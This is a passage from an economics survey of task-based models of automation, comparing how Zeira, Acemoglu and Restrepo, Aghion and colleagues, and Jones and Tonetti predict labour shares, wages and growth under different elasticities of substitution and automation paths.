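In the remaining case, the labour share can end up almost anywhere. Let f(i) = (1 − i)^μ. For machines to take over half of the tasks people still do, their productivity per dollar, relative to the wage, must rise by a factor of 2^μ, which is 2 if μ = 1 and 16 if μ = 4.

Let u = 1 − i be the distance of a task from the end of the range, so that the cutoff task is at distance x. A task that machines do at distance u costs (x/u)^μ times as much as a human task, and buyers spend (x/u)^(μ(1−σ)) times as much on it. Writing a for μ(1 − σ), the formula for the income shares becomes

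capital income / labour income = (1/x) ∫ (x/u)^a du, for u from x to 1

= (1 − x^(a−1))/(a − 1)

If a exceeds 1, x^(a−1) tends to zero as the human set shrinks. Capital's income relative to labour's then tends to 1/(a − 1), which means that the capital share tends to

1/a = 1/(μ(1 − σ))

If a is below 1, x^(a−1) grows without limit, and the capital share tends to 1. At a = 1 the ratio is −ln x, which also grows without limit, but very slowly. This derivation comes from the appendix to Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft, which covers only σ below 1. If σ is 1 or more, a is zero or negative, so by the same formula the labour share tends to zero.

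The next table follows the labour share as people's tasks dwindle, with σ = 0.5 throughout.

| Share of tasks people still do | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 59% | 67% |
| 10% | 19% | 30% | 53% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | 50% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 50% |

When people do one task in ten thousand, they still earn half of all income if μ = 4 but only half a percent if μ = 1, even though tasks are equally strong complements in both economies. In the earlier example with μ = 3 and σ = 0.5, workers earned 48% of income with 100 units of capital per worker, and their share would eventually fall to one third.

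The difference comes from the tasks that machines took over long ago. With μ = 4, machines are 16 times as productive at a task twice as far from the end as they are at the cutoff task, and buyers spend a quarter as much on it as on a human task. At ten times the cutoff's distance, they spend a hundredth as much. Old machine tasks become so cheap that they take little of total spending, and most of capital's income comes from tasks that machines took over recently. With μ = 1, buyers spend 71% as much on a task at twice the distance and still 32% as much at ten times the distance. These tasks far outnumber the few that people keep, and together they take nearly all spending.

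The economy could produce without people only if μ(1 − σ) is below the same threshold of 1. If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, one unit of capital spread over the whole range of tasks would produce 0.25 units of output with nobody working. Machines are bad at the last tasks, but firms can compensate by putting a lot of capital into them. If μ = 4 and σ is still 0.5, no finite amount of capital is enough for the last tasks, and output without people is zero. People keep a positive share of income in the long run only if production is impossible without them.

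Above the threshold, growth doesn't fade as it does when people keep a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's derivation implies that, with s for the limiting capital share, output per person grows in the long run at

growth of human productivity + (s/(1 − s)) × growth of machine productivity

This is the growth rate of a Cobb-Douglas economy in which capital has the exponent s. Suppose μ = 4 and σ = 0.5, machines improve by 3% a year and people do not improve. Output per person grows by 3% a year, the human set shrinks by 1.5% a year, and the labour share stays at 50%. The economy has a balanced growth path, even though tasks are complements and people do not improve, because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

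A low σ therefore doesn't guarantee workers a large share. With μ = 4, reducing σ from 0.5 to zero raises the long-run labour share from 50% to 75%. Raising μ from 4 to 8 at σ = 0.5 has the same effect. If μ is 1 or less, the labour share goes to zero even at σ = 0, where no task can make up for any other.

To estimate μ, Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 and choose the shape of f to fit the US capital share and their estimates of the automated share between 1950 and 2023. This gives a long-run capital share of about 36%. (The draft prints μ = 3.46 beside that figure, but the formula then gives 41%. The draft lists 3.93 for a neighbouring parameter, and that value does give 36%, so the two labels are probably swapped.) By their estimate, machines did 81% of tasks in 2023. The fit therefore covers only the first four fifths of the range, while the long-run share depends on how f behaves in the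 last fifth. Jones and Tonetti accept that this can't be settled from historical data, and simulate all three endings. If machines improve at the historical pace, the simulated economies look alike for decades.

The pattern f may also change over time. If machines improve faster at the hardest tasks than at the easy ones, the last tasks become less of an obstacle. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, growth in data pushes the capital share to 1 even when tasks are complements.

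Disagreements about the long run are often about which ending to expect rather than about σ. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts instead that AI will surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. It bases this on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, which it expects general-purpose robots to extend to physical work. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

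This is correct for the labour share, since the bottom row of the table of endings is zero at every σ. It is less clear for output. The post itself predicts that limits such as energy will hold back growth after 2030, and how much an energy shortage reduces output depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy.

The post also concedes that dementia care and sports might stay human, but says industrial expansion doesn't need them. They could still greatly affect who earns what. If buyers want such services and σ is below 1, spending shifts towards them as everything else gets cheaper. Workers doing permanently human tasks would then eventually earn nearly all income, provided the set of those tasks has a positive length, however small.

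## Zeira (1998) and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018): automation with and without new tasks

The three endings above all assume a fixed list of tasks, so people can only lose tasks to machines as the cutoff moves. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model also fixes the list. Its σ = 1 case gives such simple formulas that economists still start from it, although its predictions don't fit the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tried to fix the model by letting new tasks for people appear while machines take over old ones.

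### Zeira's model

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but require more capital. These inventions are profitable only where wages are high. If a machine costs $20,000 a year and replaces one worker, firms will buy it in a country where the worker earns $40,000, but not where the worker earns $5,000. Zeira concluded that only highly productive countries adopt these inventions, and that adoption widens their productivity lead. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, add that automation leads to more automation, because people in the remaining tasks work with more capital, which raises their wages and makes more machines worth buying.

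Aghion and colleagues give a simplified version. One unit of labour produces one unit of any human task, and one unit of capital produces one unit of any automated task. Let α be the weight of the automated tasks in output. If all tasks matter equally, α is the same as the automated share, β. Each automated task gets K/α units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1 − α) units of labour. At σ = 1, output is a geometric average of all the tasks, multiplied by general productivity A:

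Y = A (K/α)^α (L/(1 − α))^(1−α)

The parts that contain only α multiply out to a number that hardly changes, 1.89 at α = 1/3 and 2 at α = 1/2. Including that number in A leaves

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Now let A grow at a rate g, and let firms invest a constant fraction of output. Capital per person must eventually grow as fast as output per person, because investment is tied to output. Growth in output per person is therefore g plus α times itself, which gives

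long-run growth = g/(1 − α)

A 1% rise in A raises output by 1%, which raises investment and eventually capital by 1%. The extra capital raises output by another α%, and so on. The more tasks machines do, the larger α is and the more each round adds. If g, the growth rate of A, is 1.2% a year, output per person grows by 1.8% a year when α is 1/3 and by 2.4% when α is 1/2.

The capital share is also α. If machines had gone from a third of tasks to half of them during the twentieth century, US growth should have risen by a third and the labour share should have fallen from 67% to 50%. Neither happened, since growth and the capital share were both roughly stable. Nakamura and Zeira accept the criticism. They say that the 1998 model has two shortcomings, a labour share that goes to zero in the long run and a TFP growth rate of zero. (The g in the formula above comes from the simplified version.)

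### Explosive growth without full automation

At σ = 1, a fixed set of human tasks slows growth but doesn't cap output. If machines also do some of the research, output can become infinite in finite time while people still have tasks in both production and research. Aghion and colleagues derive the condition for this in their third example of a "singularity".

Suppose that output is A^ε K^α L^(1−α), where A is now the stock of ideas and ε measures how much ideas raise output. The number of new ideas each year is proportional to K^b A^φ, where b is the automated share of research tasks. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help, and negative if the easy discoveries have already gone. The numbers of workers and researchers are constant. For φ below 1, growth explodes if

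(ε/(1 − α)) × (b/(1 − φ)) > 1

The two factors describe a loop between ideas and capital. If the stock of ideas rises by 1%, capital eventually rises by ε/(1 − α)%. If capital rises by 1%, the stock of ideas eventually rises by b/(1 − φ)%. With ε = 1, α = ½ and φ = 0, an extra 1% of ideas leads to 2% more capital. If machines do 60% of research tasks (b = 0.6), that capital leads to 1.2% more ideas, so each round is larger than the one before. If they do 40% (b = 0.4), it leads to only 0.8% more ideas, and the effect dies out.

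If σ is below 1 in both production and research, the tasks left to people would eventually limit both, and an explosion would require machines to do everything. At σ = 1, the outcome depends heavily on φ. If φ is −1 in the example above, an explosion would require b to exceed 1, which is impossible. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find, which points to a low φ. In a margin note to the chapter, Jones says the last step of the printed proof is wrong and refers readers to a correct proof by Phil Trammell, so the condition still holds.

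### A range of tasks that moves

A model can fit the stable history in at least two ways. People can keep losing tasks while σ below 1 makes their remaining tasks more valuable, as in Aghion and colleagues' model. Or people can gain new tasks as fast as they lose old ones, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2017; final version 2018).

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the tasks in use run from N − 1 to N rather than from 0 to 1. When N rises, new tasks enter at the top and the oldest ones drop out at the bottom, so the range always has length 1. Machines can do the tasks up to I, with productivity 1 in each. People can do every task, and their productivity ψL(i) is higher in newer ones. If firms use machines wherever they can, people do the tasks from I to N, a range of length N − I, and machines do the remaining share, β = 1 − (N − I).

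The limit I distinguishes this model from those in which firms only compare costs. If the wage is high enough, a machine would be cheaper than a person at the first task beyond I, but nobody has invented that machine yet. When somebody does, firms save money immediately. If machines are too expensive for some of the tasks they can already do, raising I changes nothing, because firms already leave some of the existing technology unused.

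Acemoglu and Restrepo offer the model as an answer to the economist Wassily Leontief, who suggested in 1983 that machines might displace workers as they had displaced horses. They reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. Railways, for instance, replaced stagecoaches but also needed engineers, conductors and repairmen.

### How one more automated task affects wages

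Suppose first that N stays the same and I rises. To keep the algebra short, let people be equally productive in all tasks and let the amounts of capital and labour be fixed. The wage and the rental rate are then

w = (Y(1 − β)/L)^(1/σ) and r = (Yβ/K)^(1/σ)

Automation raises β. The same workers crowd into fewer tasks and the same capital spreads over more, so the wage falls relative to the rental rate by (1/σ) × Δβ/(β(1 − β)). Output growth is the average of growth in w and r, weighted by the income shares. For a small change, this gives

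growth of w = growth of Y − (capital share/σ) × Δβ/(β(1 − β))

The first term is the productivity effect. Firms replace labour with cheaper capital, which raises output and therefore the demand for the tasks that people still do. The second term is the displacement effect, which pushes wages down because people have fewer tasks to do. This effect is larger when σ is low, as in the earlier example of a skill group that loses tasks.

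The productivity effect depends on how much money automating a task saves. With the price of output set at 1, it equals Δβ × (w^(1−σ) − r^(1−σ))/(1 − σ), or Δβ × ln(w/r) at σ = 1. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, σ is 1 and there are 20 units of capital per worker, so the wage is 20 times the rental rate. Automating another 1% of tasks raises output by 3%. The displacement effect is 2%, so the wage rises by 1%. With only two units of capital per worker, the displacement effect is still 2%, but output rises by 0.7%, so the wage falls by 1.3%.

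The next table shows a larger step, from β = 0.5 to β = 0.6.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 units of capital per worker** | | | |
| Change in output | +10% | +5% | +2% |
| Change in wage | −22% | −16% | −9% |
| Labour share | 67% → 47% | 50% → 40% | 41% → 37% |
| **20 units of capital per worker** | | | |
| Change in output | +47% | +32% | +12% |
| Change in wage | +39% | +6% | −5% |
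| Labour share | 95% → 90% | 50% → 40% | 18% → 15% |

The labour share falls in every column. A low σ makes the change in the wage larger, whether the wage rises or falls. When capital is scarce, machines reduce costs only a little, and complementarity makes the wage fall further. Wages rise strongly when capital is plentiful, because human tasks were limiting output and automating some of them raises it a great deal.

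When machines do half of all tasks (β = 0.5), a little more automation raises the wage only if capital per worker exceeds 3 at σ = 0.5, or 7.4 at σ = 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo state that such a threshold always exists. But with a fixed workforce and equal productivity, when σ is above 1 the threshold exists only while β is below 1/σ, which is half of all tasks at σ = 2. At higher β, more automation lowers the wage however much capital there is.

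Automation hurts wages most when it is only slightly cheaper than the labor it replaces. A machine that cuts the cost of a task by 2% displaces as many people as one that cuts it by 80%, but it creates far less demand for their work elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues call automation with such small savings "so-so" automation.

Automation also reduces employment in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. The household that supplies the labour also owns the machines, and it chooses to work less because its total income rises by more than its wage. This is a rather benign picture of falling employment, because real workers who lose tasks to machines often own few machines themselves.

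### What new tasks do

A rise in N gives people a new task and takes an old one away from machines. This raises output if a person can do the new task more cheaply than a machine did the old one. Suppose a machine does the old task for $10 a unit. If a worker who earns $30 an hour can produce four units of the new task per hour, each unit costs $7.50.

New tasks benefit workers by raising output and by giving them more tasks to spread over. Acemoglu and colleagues call the second gain the reinstatement effect. In the model, new tasks therefore always raise the wage and the labour share, while the return on capital may fall.

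New tasks and tools that make people better at their existing tasks can affect wages differently, depending on σ. Suppose a small group of workers can't move into other tasks and total output is constant. If the group's set of tasks grows by 10%, its wage rises by 21% at σ = 0.5 and by 5% at σ = 2. If the group instead becomes 10% more productive in its existing tasks, its wage falls by 9% at σ = 0.5, because the price of its output drops by more than its productivity rises. At σ = 2, its wage rises by 5%, the same as with new tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues, who assume that σ is below 1, therefore object to the common view that technology must be good for workers if it "augments" them.

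Acemoglu and Restrepo use data on new job titles as evidence that new tasks matter. About 70% of US software developers held a new title in 2000, and "radiology technician" was a new title in 1990. Between 1980 and 2015, employment grew 0.41% a year faster in occupations that started with a share of new titles 10 percentage points higher. They calculate that this extra growth accounts for about 60% of the roughly 50 million jobs the US added. This is a correlation, though, and new titles may multiply in occupations that were going to grow anyway.

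### Automation and new tasks over the long run

So far the capital stock has been fixed. Over time, automation raises the return on capital, so people save more and capital accumulates until the return falls back to the level savers require. As with machines made to order at a constant cost, all of the productivity gain then goes to wages. With a labour share of two thirds, a small innovation that raises productivity by 1% eventually raises the wage by 1.5%. Automation therefore always raises wages in the long run, though by almost nothing if it is so-so. It still reduces the labour share. The extra capital reverses part of this fall if σ is below 1 and adds to it if σ is above 1.

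Balanced growth requires I and N to rise at the same rate. Suppose both rise by 0.02 a year and people do 60% of tasks. People then do each new task for 30 years and machines do it for the next 20, after which it disappears. If people's productivity rises by 1% with every 0.01 step up the task range, output per person grows by 2% a year.

Automation never stops on this path, but the labour share is constant for every value of σ. People's productivity in their current tasks grows at the same rate as capital per worker, so neither input becomes scarcer relative to the other. The elasticity affects only the size of the share. The constant share depends on the assumption that machines are equally productive in every automated task. Acemoglu and Restrepo say that without this assumption, balanced growth would require other changes to the model.

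The economy can also end up fully automated instead of settling into balanced growth. Suppose machines do all the work and each dollar of capital produces 15 cents of output a year. If savers need only 9 cents to cover wear and make further saving worthwhile, capital is cheap enough for the economy to keep growing. People are then too expensive to employ even in the newest tasks, so nobody has a reason to invent new ones, and the labour share goes to zero. If each dollar of capital produced only 6 cents, machines could not profitably do everything, and people would keep some of the work.

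### Why research might return to balance

To explain why inventors would produce automation and new tasks at the same speed, Acemoglu and Restrepo add a fixed number of scientists, who choose between the two kinds of research according to what each pays. A new machine is worth more when a person costs much more than a machine at the cutoff task, and a new task is worth more when a person would do it much more cheaply than a machine did the task it replaces.

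To illustrate these incentives, suppose that σ = 1, people are 2.7 times as productive at the newest task as at the oldest, and the rental rate is about 10% above the level at which machines could profitably do everything. If people do 60% of tasks, a person costs 14% more than a machine at the cutoff and 37% less at the newest task.

Suppose a series of inventions cuts the human set to 50% of tasks. Once capital has adjusted, the wage is about 2% higher. But people are 10% more productive at the new cutoff task than at the old one, so a person there costs only 5% more than a machine, which makes automating the next task much less attractive than before. A person's advantage at the newest task barely changes, falling from 37% to 36%. Scientists therefore move from automation to new tasks until the human set returns to its old size.

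The rise in the wage also makes new tasks slightly less profitable, which works against the correction. The economy returns to balance only if the reward for automation falls by more than the reward for new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that this happens near the balanced path if capital is not too cheap, scientists are productive enough at automating tasks compared with inventing them, and growth is not too fast. When scientists are less productive at automation, there can be several balanced paths, or none with any automation.

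This process undoes a chance run of automation inventions, but not a permanent change that makes automation easier to invent. After a permanent change, the economy settles on a new path with a lower labour share and lower employment. Productivity growth may slow during the transition because fewer scientists are inventing new tasks.

The correction also depends on patent law. In the main model, an inventor has to compensate the owner of the technology that the invention replaces, so research is profitable only to the extent that it improves on what exists. If inventors can instead take over the old owner's profits, they no longer care how cheaply people were doing the task. The balanced path is then unstable, and the economy drifts towards full automation or none, unless automation becomes harder as it gets closer to the newest tasks. Real patent systems rarely make inventors compensate everyone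 whose product they make obsolete, so this seems a serious weakness in the argument that markets will restore balance.

Wage inequality can grow even when the labour share is stable. In a version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model with two skill levels, skilled workers have the advantage in new tasks, so both automation and new tasks widen the wage gap at first. The gap stops growing only if less skilled workers eventually become as good as skilled ones at each task as the task becomes standardised. If they always remain somewhat less productive, machines and skilled workers leave them an ever smaller set of tasks, and the gap grows without limit.

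### Can extra tasks help when tasks are complements?

Nakamura and Zeira combine automation with new tasks in another way. In their model, the range runs from 0 to T, and T grows while no task ever disappears. They show that firms would adopt the added tasks only if σ is above 1. To see why, spread a fixed amount X of labour evenly over the T tasks. Total output is then

Y = X T^(1/(σ−1))

Doubling the number of tasks doubles output at σ = 2, where tasks are substitutes and an extra one is a new option. At σ = 0.5, tasks are complements, so an extra one is more work that has to be done before anything is finished, and doubling their number cuts output to a quarter. This seems to be a problem for the view that tasks are complements and that new ones protect workers.

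Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid it because each new task replaces an old one, so the number of tasks never changes and the gain comes from replacing a task with a better version of it. Their examples of tasks that dropped out are early power looms, which don't fit into modern textile production, and the bookkeeping methods of the last two centuries.

Nakamura and Zeira give two answers. The first is that firms would rather keep every task ever developed, but this follows only from Nakamura and Zeira's condition that σ is above 1. With σ below 1, firms would want to drop tasks, and technology has to impose a fixed length of 1 on them. The second answer is that tasks are human needs, which rarely disappear. People still grow wheat and olives and still need transport, though machines now provide it.

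The two sides mean different things by a task. If a task is a need, such as transport, replacing a stagecoach with a train only changes how people meet it. If a task is a particular way of working, old tasks do disappear. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's result also requires that work done by people replace work done by machines. The data on job titles show that people take up new work, but not that it replaces anything automated.

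In a more recent version, Acemoglu and colleagues let the number of tasks grow without removing old ones. Output in this version depends on an average over tasks rather than a sum, so spreading the same labour over twice as many tasks leaves output unchanged. A new task raises output whenever it costs less than the final good, even if σ is below 1. They interpret this as a reorganisation of the whole production process, such as a finer division of labour. This answers the objection mathematically, but only by assuming that extra tasks are harmless in themselves. Whether that is true probably depends on the task, since a new design tool may reorganise a firm's work while a new compliance check may simply add to it.

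Nakamura and Zeira's model, with σ above 1, gives a more optimistic prediction about unemployment. Firms automate only if wages are high enough. If the labour share stays above zero, wages can be high enough only if human tasks multiply faster than automated ones. Automation then displaces a smaller fraction of the workforce each year, and the unemployment it causes tends to zero. But Nakamura and Zeira assume that the labour share stays above zero, so their model can't show that it will. They also advise treating the unemployment prediction with caution.

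### The balance since 1980

Acemoglu and Restrepo's recent work focuses more on measuring the two effects than on proving that they balance. In the study of 500 groups of US workers described earlier, Acemoglu and colleagues also estimate the effect of new tasks. Between 1980 and 2016, the wage of a group that gained 10% more tasks in this way rose by 8.5% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person rose by 26%. Automation and new tasks together account for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups. Measures of technology that simply makes skilled workers more productive explain at most a few percentage points.

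These estimates compare groups with each other, so they cannot show how much automation raised or lowered wages overall. The productivity effect reaches every group, so it drops out of the comparison. To estimate it, Acemoglu and colleagues must impose the model's structure, including a value for σ taken from other research. Acemoglu's 2026 paper with Loebbing extends the displacement effect to a continuum of skills.

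There is little sign so far of a return to balance. *Automation and New Tasks* (Restrepo, 2019) attributes the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this could be a long but temporary run of automation, after which the labour share would recover, or a permanent shift in what is easy to invent, which would keep the labour share lower. Three decades of data are not enough to tell which it is.

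## Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) and Jones and Liu (2024): stable shares with ever fewer human tasks

The creation of new tasks may explain why the labour share held fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues offer another possible explanation, in which the set of tasks is fixed and machines eventually do almost all of them, yet people can still earn two thirds of income. This result requires tasks to be complements and technology to meet some strict conditions, which Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu relax in a later model.

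### Two forces on income shares

As in the simplified Zeira model, every task productivity is 1, so each automated task has an output of K/β and each human task an output of L/(1 − β). By the definition of σ, a task's price varies with its output to the power −1/σ. Spending on the task, which is price times output, therefore varies with output to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Adding up the spending on each side gives

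capital income / labour income = β(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) / ((1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^((σ−1)/σ))

= (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The first factor rises with automation at every σ, because capital earns income from more tasks. The second factor is the effect of more machines per worker, and its direction depends on σ.

| Capital share | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, K/L = 4 | 20% | 50% | 67% |
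| β = 0.6, K/L = 4 (more automation) | 36% | 60% | 71% |
| β = 0.5, K/L = 8 (more machines) | 11% | 50% | 74% |

At σ = 0.5, doubling the number of machines halves capital's income relative to labour's, because the output of each machine task doubles but its relative price falls by three quarters.

So when tasks are complements, automation and capital accumulation push the capital share in opposite directions. If β rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at σ = 0.5, the share stays at 20% as long as capital per worker rises from 4 to 9. In general, the share is constant if

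growth of β = (1 − β)(1 − σ) × growth of K/L

At σ = 1, capital accumulation does not offset the fall in labour's share caused by automation. Above 1, it lowers labour's share further, so the stock of machines would have to shrink to keep the share constant.

Aghion and colleagues call this a knife-edge condition, since automation has to slow down at exactly the right rate. They take the pace of automation as given and work out what follows from different paths, so they don't explain why it would slow at that rate. Their reason is that economists know too little about how research leads to automation.

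### Why automation acts like better labour

Automation also changes effective capital, BK, and effective labour, AL. With task productivities of 1 and σ = 0.5, B is 1/β² and A is 1/(1 − β)².

| Automated share, β | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (multiplies capital) | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| A (multiplies labour) | 4 | 6.25 | 100 | 10,000 |

The fall in B is the capital-depleting effect described earlier, also called capital dilution. Firms can use machines for more tasks, but when tasks are complements, that gain is smaller than the loss from spreading the machines more thinly.

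Automation can raise output even as it dilutes capital. With one worker and four units of capital, moving β from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces effective capital from 16 to 11 and raises effective labour from 4 to 6.25. Output rises from 3.2 to 4 because labour was the scarcer input. Automation raises output only while each machine task gets more capital than each human task gets labour, which at K/L = 4 means β below 0.8.

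This matters for long-run growth because of Hirofumi Uzawa's 1961 theorem, which says that on a balanced growth path, technical progress must have the same overall effect as workers becoming more productive. At σ = 1, any kind of progress has this effect. Capital keeps up with output because firms invest part of output in new machines. The number of workers doesn't keep up, so technology has to make up the difference. In a 2023 review of Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, the economist Phil Trammell calls the picture this suggests absurd, because workers move ever faster while unchanged machines pile up beside them, whereas in reality it is mostly the machines that change.

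The table shows how to reconcile the two. As β approaches 1, B barely falls any further, while A grows without limit. Further automation then has almost exactly the same effect as making workers better at their tasks, even though their abilities haven't changed.

### The balanced path

Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. Effective labour then grows at the rate

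θ/(1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of 2%. If firms invest 21% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the ratio of capital to output settles at 21/(2 + 5) = 3. The capital share is (BK/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), and B tends to 1, so the capital share tends to 3^(−1), or one third.

Aghion and colleagues simulate such an economy, starting with no automation. The capital share rises slowly from zero towards one third. The next table approximates this rise by holding the capital–output ratio at 3.

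| Share of tasks people still do | Years since the start | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 8% |
| 10% | 230 | 27% |
| 1% | 461 | 33% |

When people do 1% of tasks, they earn 67% of income, and buyers spend about 200 times as much on a human task as on a machine task. A sector such as farming therefore shrinks as a share of the economy as machines gradually take over its tasks. Capital's share of income stays at a third only because machines keep taking over tasks from people.

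The one-third figure depends on the chosen parameter values. The table below gives long-run growth and the capital share for other speeds of automation and elasticities, with the same rates of investment and depreciation.

| Remaining tasks automated per year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | growth 1.4%, share 6% | growth 2%, share 33% | growth 4%, share 75% |
| 2% | growth 2.9%, share 10% | growth 4%, share 43% | growth 8%, share 85% |
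| 4% | growth 5.7%, share 21% | growth 8%, share 62% | growth 16%, share 100% |

Balanced growth breaks down in the bottom right-hand cell. When machines do everything, one unit of capital produces at most one unit of output a year, so capital can't grow faster than the investment rate minus wear, which is 16% a year. If automation raises effective labour faster than that, capital becomes the scarce input and its share goes to 100%. At σ = 0.5, this happens when machines take on at least 8% of the remaining tasks each year. Aghion and colleagues credit Restrepo with working out this limit.

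Seth Benzell, the other reviewer for The Unjournal, objects to the assumption of a constant investment rate. In models where young people save out of their wages and old people spend, a fall in the labour share reduces saving, and Benzell and co-authors have found that automation can then leave later generations poorer. In the example above, if investment fell from 21% to 14% of output while growth stayed at 2%, the capital–output ratio would be 2 rather than 3. The capital share would rise to 50%, because machines would be scarcer, and output would be 25% lower than on the original path.

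### When machines also get better

The balanced path also requires that nothing improves except the range of tasks machines can do, so a 2020 tractor can be no better than a 1920 one. Aghion and colleagues agree that this is too extreme. With a capital–output ratio of 3 and σ = 0.5, if machines improve by 1% a year, the capital share halves about every 70 years and tends to zero. Jones and Tonetti estimate in their January 2026 draft that the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of labour and general productivity combined. If machines improved by 5% a year, the share would halve in 14 years.

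Better machines could solve this problem by exactly offsetting capital dilution, so that B times machine productivity stays constant. Aghion and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to future research. It can't work for long because B never falls below 1. If machines already do 81% of tasks, which is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for 2023, B is 1.52 at σ = 0.5. Machines could then improve by another 52% in total before B times machine productivity had to rise.

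Two further simulations add general technical progress, and both lose balanced growth. In one, general productivity rises by 2% a year and automation proceeds at just the speed that keeps the capital share constant for 150 years. Growth then speeds up the whole time, because

growth of output = growth of general productivity + β × growth of capital

If capital grows about as fast as output, growth is 2%/(1 − β), or 2.7% when machines do a quarter of tasks and 4% when they do half. The simplified Zeira model has the same growth formula. Growth therefore still accelerates as machines take over more tasks, which counted against that model, even though the capital share no longer rises.

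The other simulation switches automation on and off every 30 years while general productivity rises by 0.4% a year. The capital share rises when automation is on and falls when it is off. Around year 100 the economy has a high capital share and slow growth, much like the United States in recent years. But Aghion and colleagues say other parameter values give quite different outcomes, including a different long-run trend in the capital share. Trammell calls the exercise ad hoc and points out that fluctuations in automation will obviously produce fluctuations in everything else.

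Trammell thinks the simpler model's slowly rising capital share was already a strength. Thomas Piketty has documented that the capital share and the capital–output ratio rose together. In a formula with only total capital and total labour, this implies that capital and labour are substitutes, but in a model with automation it doesn't. At σ = 0.5, a rise in the capital–output ratio from 2.5 to 3 and in β from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the capital share from 26% to 30%, even though tasks are strong complements.

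The industry data in Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) don't show which force is stronger. Motor vehicle makers bought more than 56% of new industrial robots in 2014, and no other industry bought as much as 12%. The capital share in transport equipment has risen substantially in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but fell in Italy and the United Kingdom after 1995. By 2014 it was above 50% in the United States and around 20% in the United Kingdom. Across US industries, the change in the capital share between 2004 and 2014 had little relation to the number of robots installed. A study by Graetz and Michaels, also cited there, found no systematic link between robots and income shares, though robot use was associated with higher labour productivity.

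Trammell counts this as support for the model, since two opposing forces could cancel out. The support is weak because robots were still a small part of the capital stock, and market power and the decline of unions also affect the capital share. Benzell adds that some of the measured rise is probably profit rather than a return on machines.

### Automating research

Aghion and colleagues also treat research as a set of tasks, such as finding data, sequencing genomes and solving equations, with machines doing a share β of them. Let A now stand for the stock of ideas and S for the number of researchers, and suppose people make goods with labour and ideas alone. If σ is below 1 and machines are plentiful, researchers are the scarce input, so the number of new ideas per year is proportional to

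A^φ × S × (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ))

where φ, as before, describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones.

If machines go from doing half of research tasks to three quarters, once and for all, the same researchers have half as many tasks, so each task gets twice as many people. Fewer tasks also hold research back, which at σ = 0.5 doubles the result again and makes research four times as fast. With φ = 0, the stock of ideas eventually becomes four times as large as it would have been, so four times as many new ideas is the same percentage growth as before. A single round of automation therefore makes people permanently richer without permanently raising growth, as long as φ is below 1.

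Continuing automation does raise growth permanently. If machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year, then in the long run

growth of ideas = (θ/(1 − σ) + growth in the number of researchers) / (1 − φ)

With θ = 1% and σ = φ = 0.5, a constant number of researchers produces 4% growth a year. Without automation, the formula gives zero growth. Economists have usually thought that sustained growth requires ever more researchers, which is a worry when populations stop growing. Here the same researchers are spread over fewer and fewer tasks, so the number working on each task keeps rising.

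The formula holds only if machines for research stay plentiful. When only labour makes goods, capital grows no faster than ideas, and with a constant number of researchers this keeps machines plentiful only if φ is at least zero. If φ is negative, machines eventually become the scarce input in research and growth fades. This limitation matters because of the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. It disappears if machines also take over goods production at the same pace, because capital then grows faster. For example, with φ = −1, θ = 1% and σ = 0.5, ideas grow by 1% a year and output by 3%.

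None of this makes growth explode, because people always do some of the research tasks, and those tasks limit the rest. At the higher elasticity of σ = 1, even a single round of automation would raise growth permanently. Above 1, research can continue without researchers, and accumulating capital can make growth explode with no new automation. Aghion and colleagues see this as a reason to believe that σ is below 1.

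Once machines do every research task, the limit is gone, and growth explodes if φ is above zero. In a simplified version where capital rises in line with ideas, output becomes infinite after

1/(φ × initial growth rate)

years. Starting from 2% growth, that is 100 years at φ = 0.5 and 500 years at φ = 0.1.

Trammell's main objection to this part is that the model takes the rate of research automation as given and constant, when automation is presumably itself a product of research. Allowing for that can make growth explosive. Suppose each doubling of the stock of ideas lets machines take over a fixed fraction of the research tasks that people still do. With σ = φ = 0.5, output becomes infinite in finite time if that fraction is above 16%, even though people still do some research tasks at every moment before then. The original version therefore avoids an explosion because automation proceeds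 at a steady pace, as well as because some tasks remain human. A steady pace seems hard to defend if AI systems contribute to the research that automates research.

### Jones and Liu: wider automation and better machines

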